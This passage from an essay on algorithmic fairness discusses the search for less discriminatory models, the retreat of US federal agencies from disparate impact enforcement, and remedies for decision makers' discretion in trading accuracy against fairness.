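where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. The first section's table has 100 people in each group, 70 of them qualified overall, and base rates of 50% and 20%. With c = 1, a perfect classifier could reach equal selection rates most cheaply by accepting 30 unqualified people from group 2, which costs 30/130, so U* is 0.77. The classifier in the table has a utility of 0.60, well below the threshold.

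This refutes the claim that mathematics alone makes a disparity unavoidable, but it is weak evidence that a firm could have done better, because the fairer rule may depend on knowing who will repay. In the fifth section's example, a lender who knew this could equalise selection rates and still be right 90% of the time. For a lender who knew only the applicants' chances of repaying, equalising the rates lowered accuracy from 78% to 74%. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are not always available or easy to find.

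Firms might also object that the search is too hard. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But Laufer and colleagues also prove that a firm with full information can efficiently get as close to that model as it likes. If the law requires only significant improvements, a firm that has come close complies.

They also tried a search that takes little compute, using real data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples, or with different random seeds, and kept the version with the smallest selection gap on an evaluation set. The table compares that version with the average of the retrained models on fresh test data. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

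| Data and model | Selection gap | Utility | How often it really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, decision tree | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Income, logistic regression | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Income, random forest, new samples | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| Income, random forest, new seeds | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| German credit, all models | none significant | none significant | under 2% |

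The random forests became fairer and more useful, but the logistic regression became fairer and less useful, so it would not qualify under their own definition. The last column suggests that courts should be careful about punishing firms for the models they passed over. A firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to have had a smaller gap, and punishing firms for this could discourage them from searching.

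US federal agencies are withdrawing from this area. The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August 2026 (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the FTC was the latest of several agencies to give up such cases, and that it argued the cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The administration also wants to end the yearly workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of employers have had to file for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency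 moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without these reports, outsiders will find it harder to notice disparities.

The agencies cannot repeal the law itself. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can still sue. States also have their own rules. Laufer and colleagues cite New Jersey's attorney general among the regulators who have told firms to look for less discriminatory algorithms.

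The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 similarly prohibits neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless those practices serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court has to judge what is necessary in each case, and the directive doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for equality.

### The objection from discretion

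If neither the law nor any theory fixes the balance, a decision maker can choose whatever suits it and say afterwards that the application required it. In the previous section's example, the four undominated models had true positive gaps ranging from 2 to 20 points, and each was best for some exchange rate between accuracy and fairness. A hospital that wanted the cheapest of the four could always name an exchange rate that justified it.

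This is a better argument for a universal weight than any claim that one weight is correct, because even an arbitrary fixed weight can stop people from adjusting it to get the result they want. But the decision maker would still be free to choose the groups, the fairness measure and the label. As the seventh section showed, even the choice of formula for a standard deviation can change which model ranks first. A universal weight would limit one kind of discretion, but it would lead to the wrong model being recommended in many applications.

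One remedy is to make decision makers declare the weight before they see any results. This stops them from choosing a weight that suits a favourite model, provided that someone outside the organisation keeps the record and that it also covers the groups, the measure and the test data. Declaring the weight first seems to conflict with the advice to look at the frontier first, though less than declaring a cap on disparity does. A lender that commits in advance to equal welfare for both groups may have to give up a quarter of its profit, whereas one that commits to an exchange rate will stop once further gains in equality require giving up more profit than the rate allows. A lender could also reduce the conflict by showing everyone the frontier for last year's applicants, recording the weight they settle on, and applying it to models built and tested on this year's.

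Declaring a weight in advance doesn't make it a good one, however. A bank can declare that it gives disparity very little weight. Critics can then ask what costs and populations the figure is based on, but they need some other means of making the bank change it.

Minimum standards have more force. In the table of lending rules, the bank prefers rule 1. If a regulator required an average utility of at least 6 for both women and men who would repay, the bank would have to move to rule 2, at a cost of one unit of profit, whatever reasons it gave for its weights. But somebody has to set the minimum, and small changes to it can have odd effects. If it were 7, the bank would choose rule 3, which lowers men's average from 9 to 7 to raise women's from 6.5 to 7. A regulator who had seen the frontier could avoid that, which is another reason to examine it before setting a minimum. Somebody also has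 to enforce the minimum, and the US federal agencies that might have done so are giving up even the weaker four-fifths rule.

Publishing the frontier lets outsiders work out the weight that a choice implies. A bank that uses rule 1 when rule 2 is available has refused to give up 0.4 units of profit per unit of benefit to the women, and critics can compare that with what it accepted elsewhere. But the bank decides which rules to publish. If it leaves out rule 2, the cheapest improvement outsiders can see is rule 3, which costs one unit of profit per unit of benefit. The bank then appears to have refused a trade two and a half times as expensive as the one it actually refused. Publication therefore works best when outsiders can get the data and search for the missing rule themselves, as plaintiffs do when they look for a less discriminatory alternative, if a court gives them access.

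The last remedy is to give the people affected by the decisions a say. If they disagree only about which point to choose on a given fairness-accuracy frontier, and each likes a point less the further it is from their favourite, a majority vote has a stable winner, which is the median voter's favourite. If they also disagree about which groups to compare and which measures to use, majority votes can contradict each other and leave no stable winner. Even in the first case, a minority that makes up a tenth of the applicants will usually lose a vote about its own error rates, so the groups would need separate representation.

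Public opinion may not favour smaller gaps either. For prison sentencing, mortgages and health insurance, respondents to the survey by Bosri and colleagues chose the most biased but fully accurate system significantly more often than an even split would predict. No option stood out in this way for hiring. Most respondents were not facing prison or looking for a mortgage, and those who were might have answered differently. *I think this is fair* cites earlier findings that people judge a system to be fairer when it decides in their favour, which is a reason to ask them before they know their own result. Asking properly also takes time. In that study, each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher choosing fairness measures for a credit model and setting a limit on each.

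The decision maker can also limit which options the people it consults may consider. In the loan example, the bank rules out every unprofitable option before the discussion of trade-offs begins. That is reasonable if the bank's figures are right, but the applicants' representatives would need to check them. The Oregon child welfare project in the sixth section gave former foster youth and caseworkers a say, but fairness reduced accuracy so little there that the project never tested whether such a group could agree on a large sacrifice.
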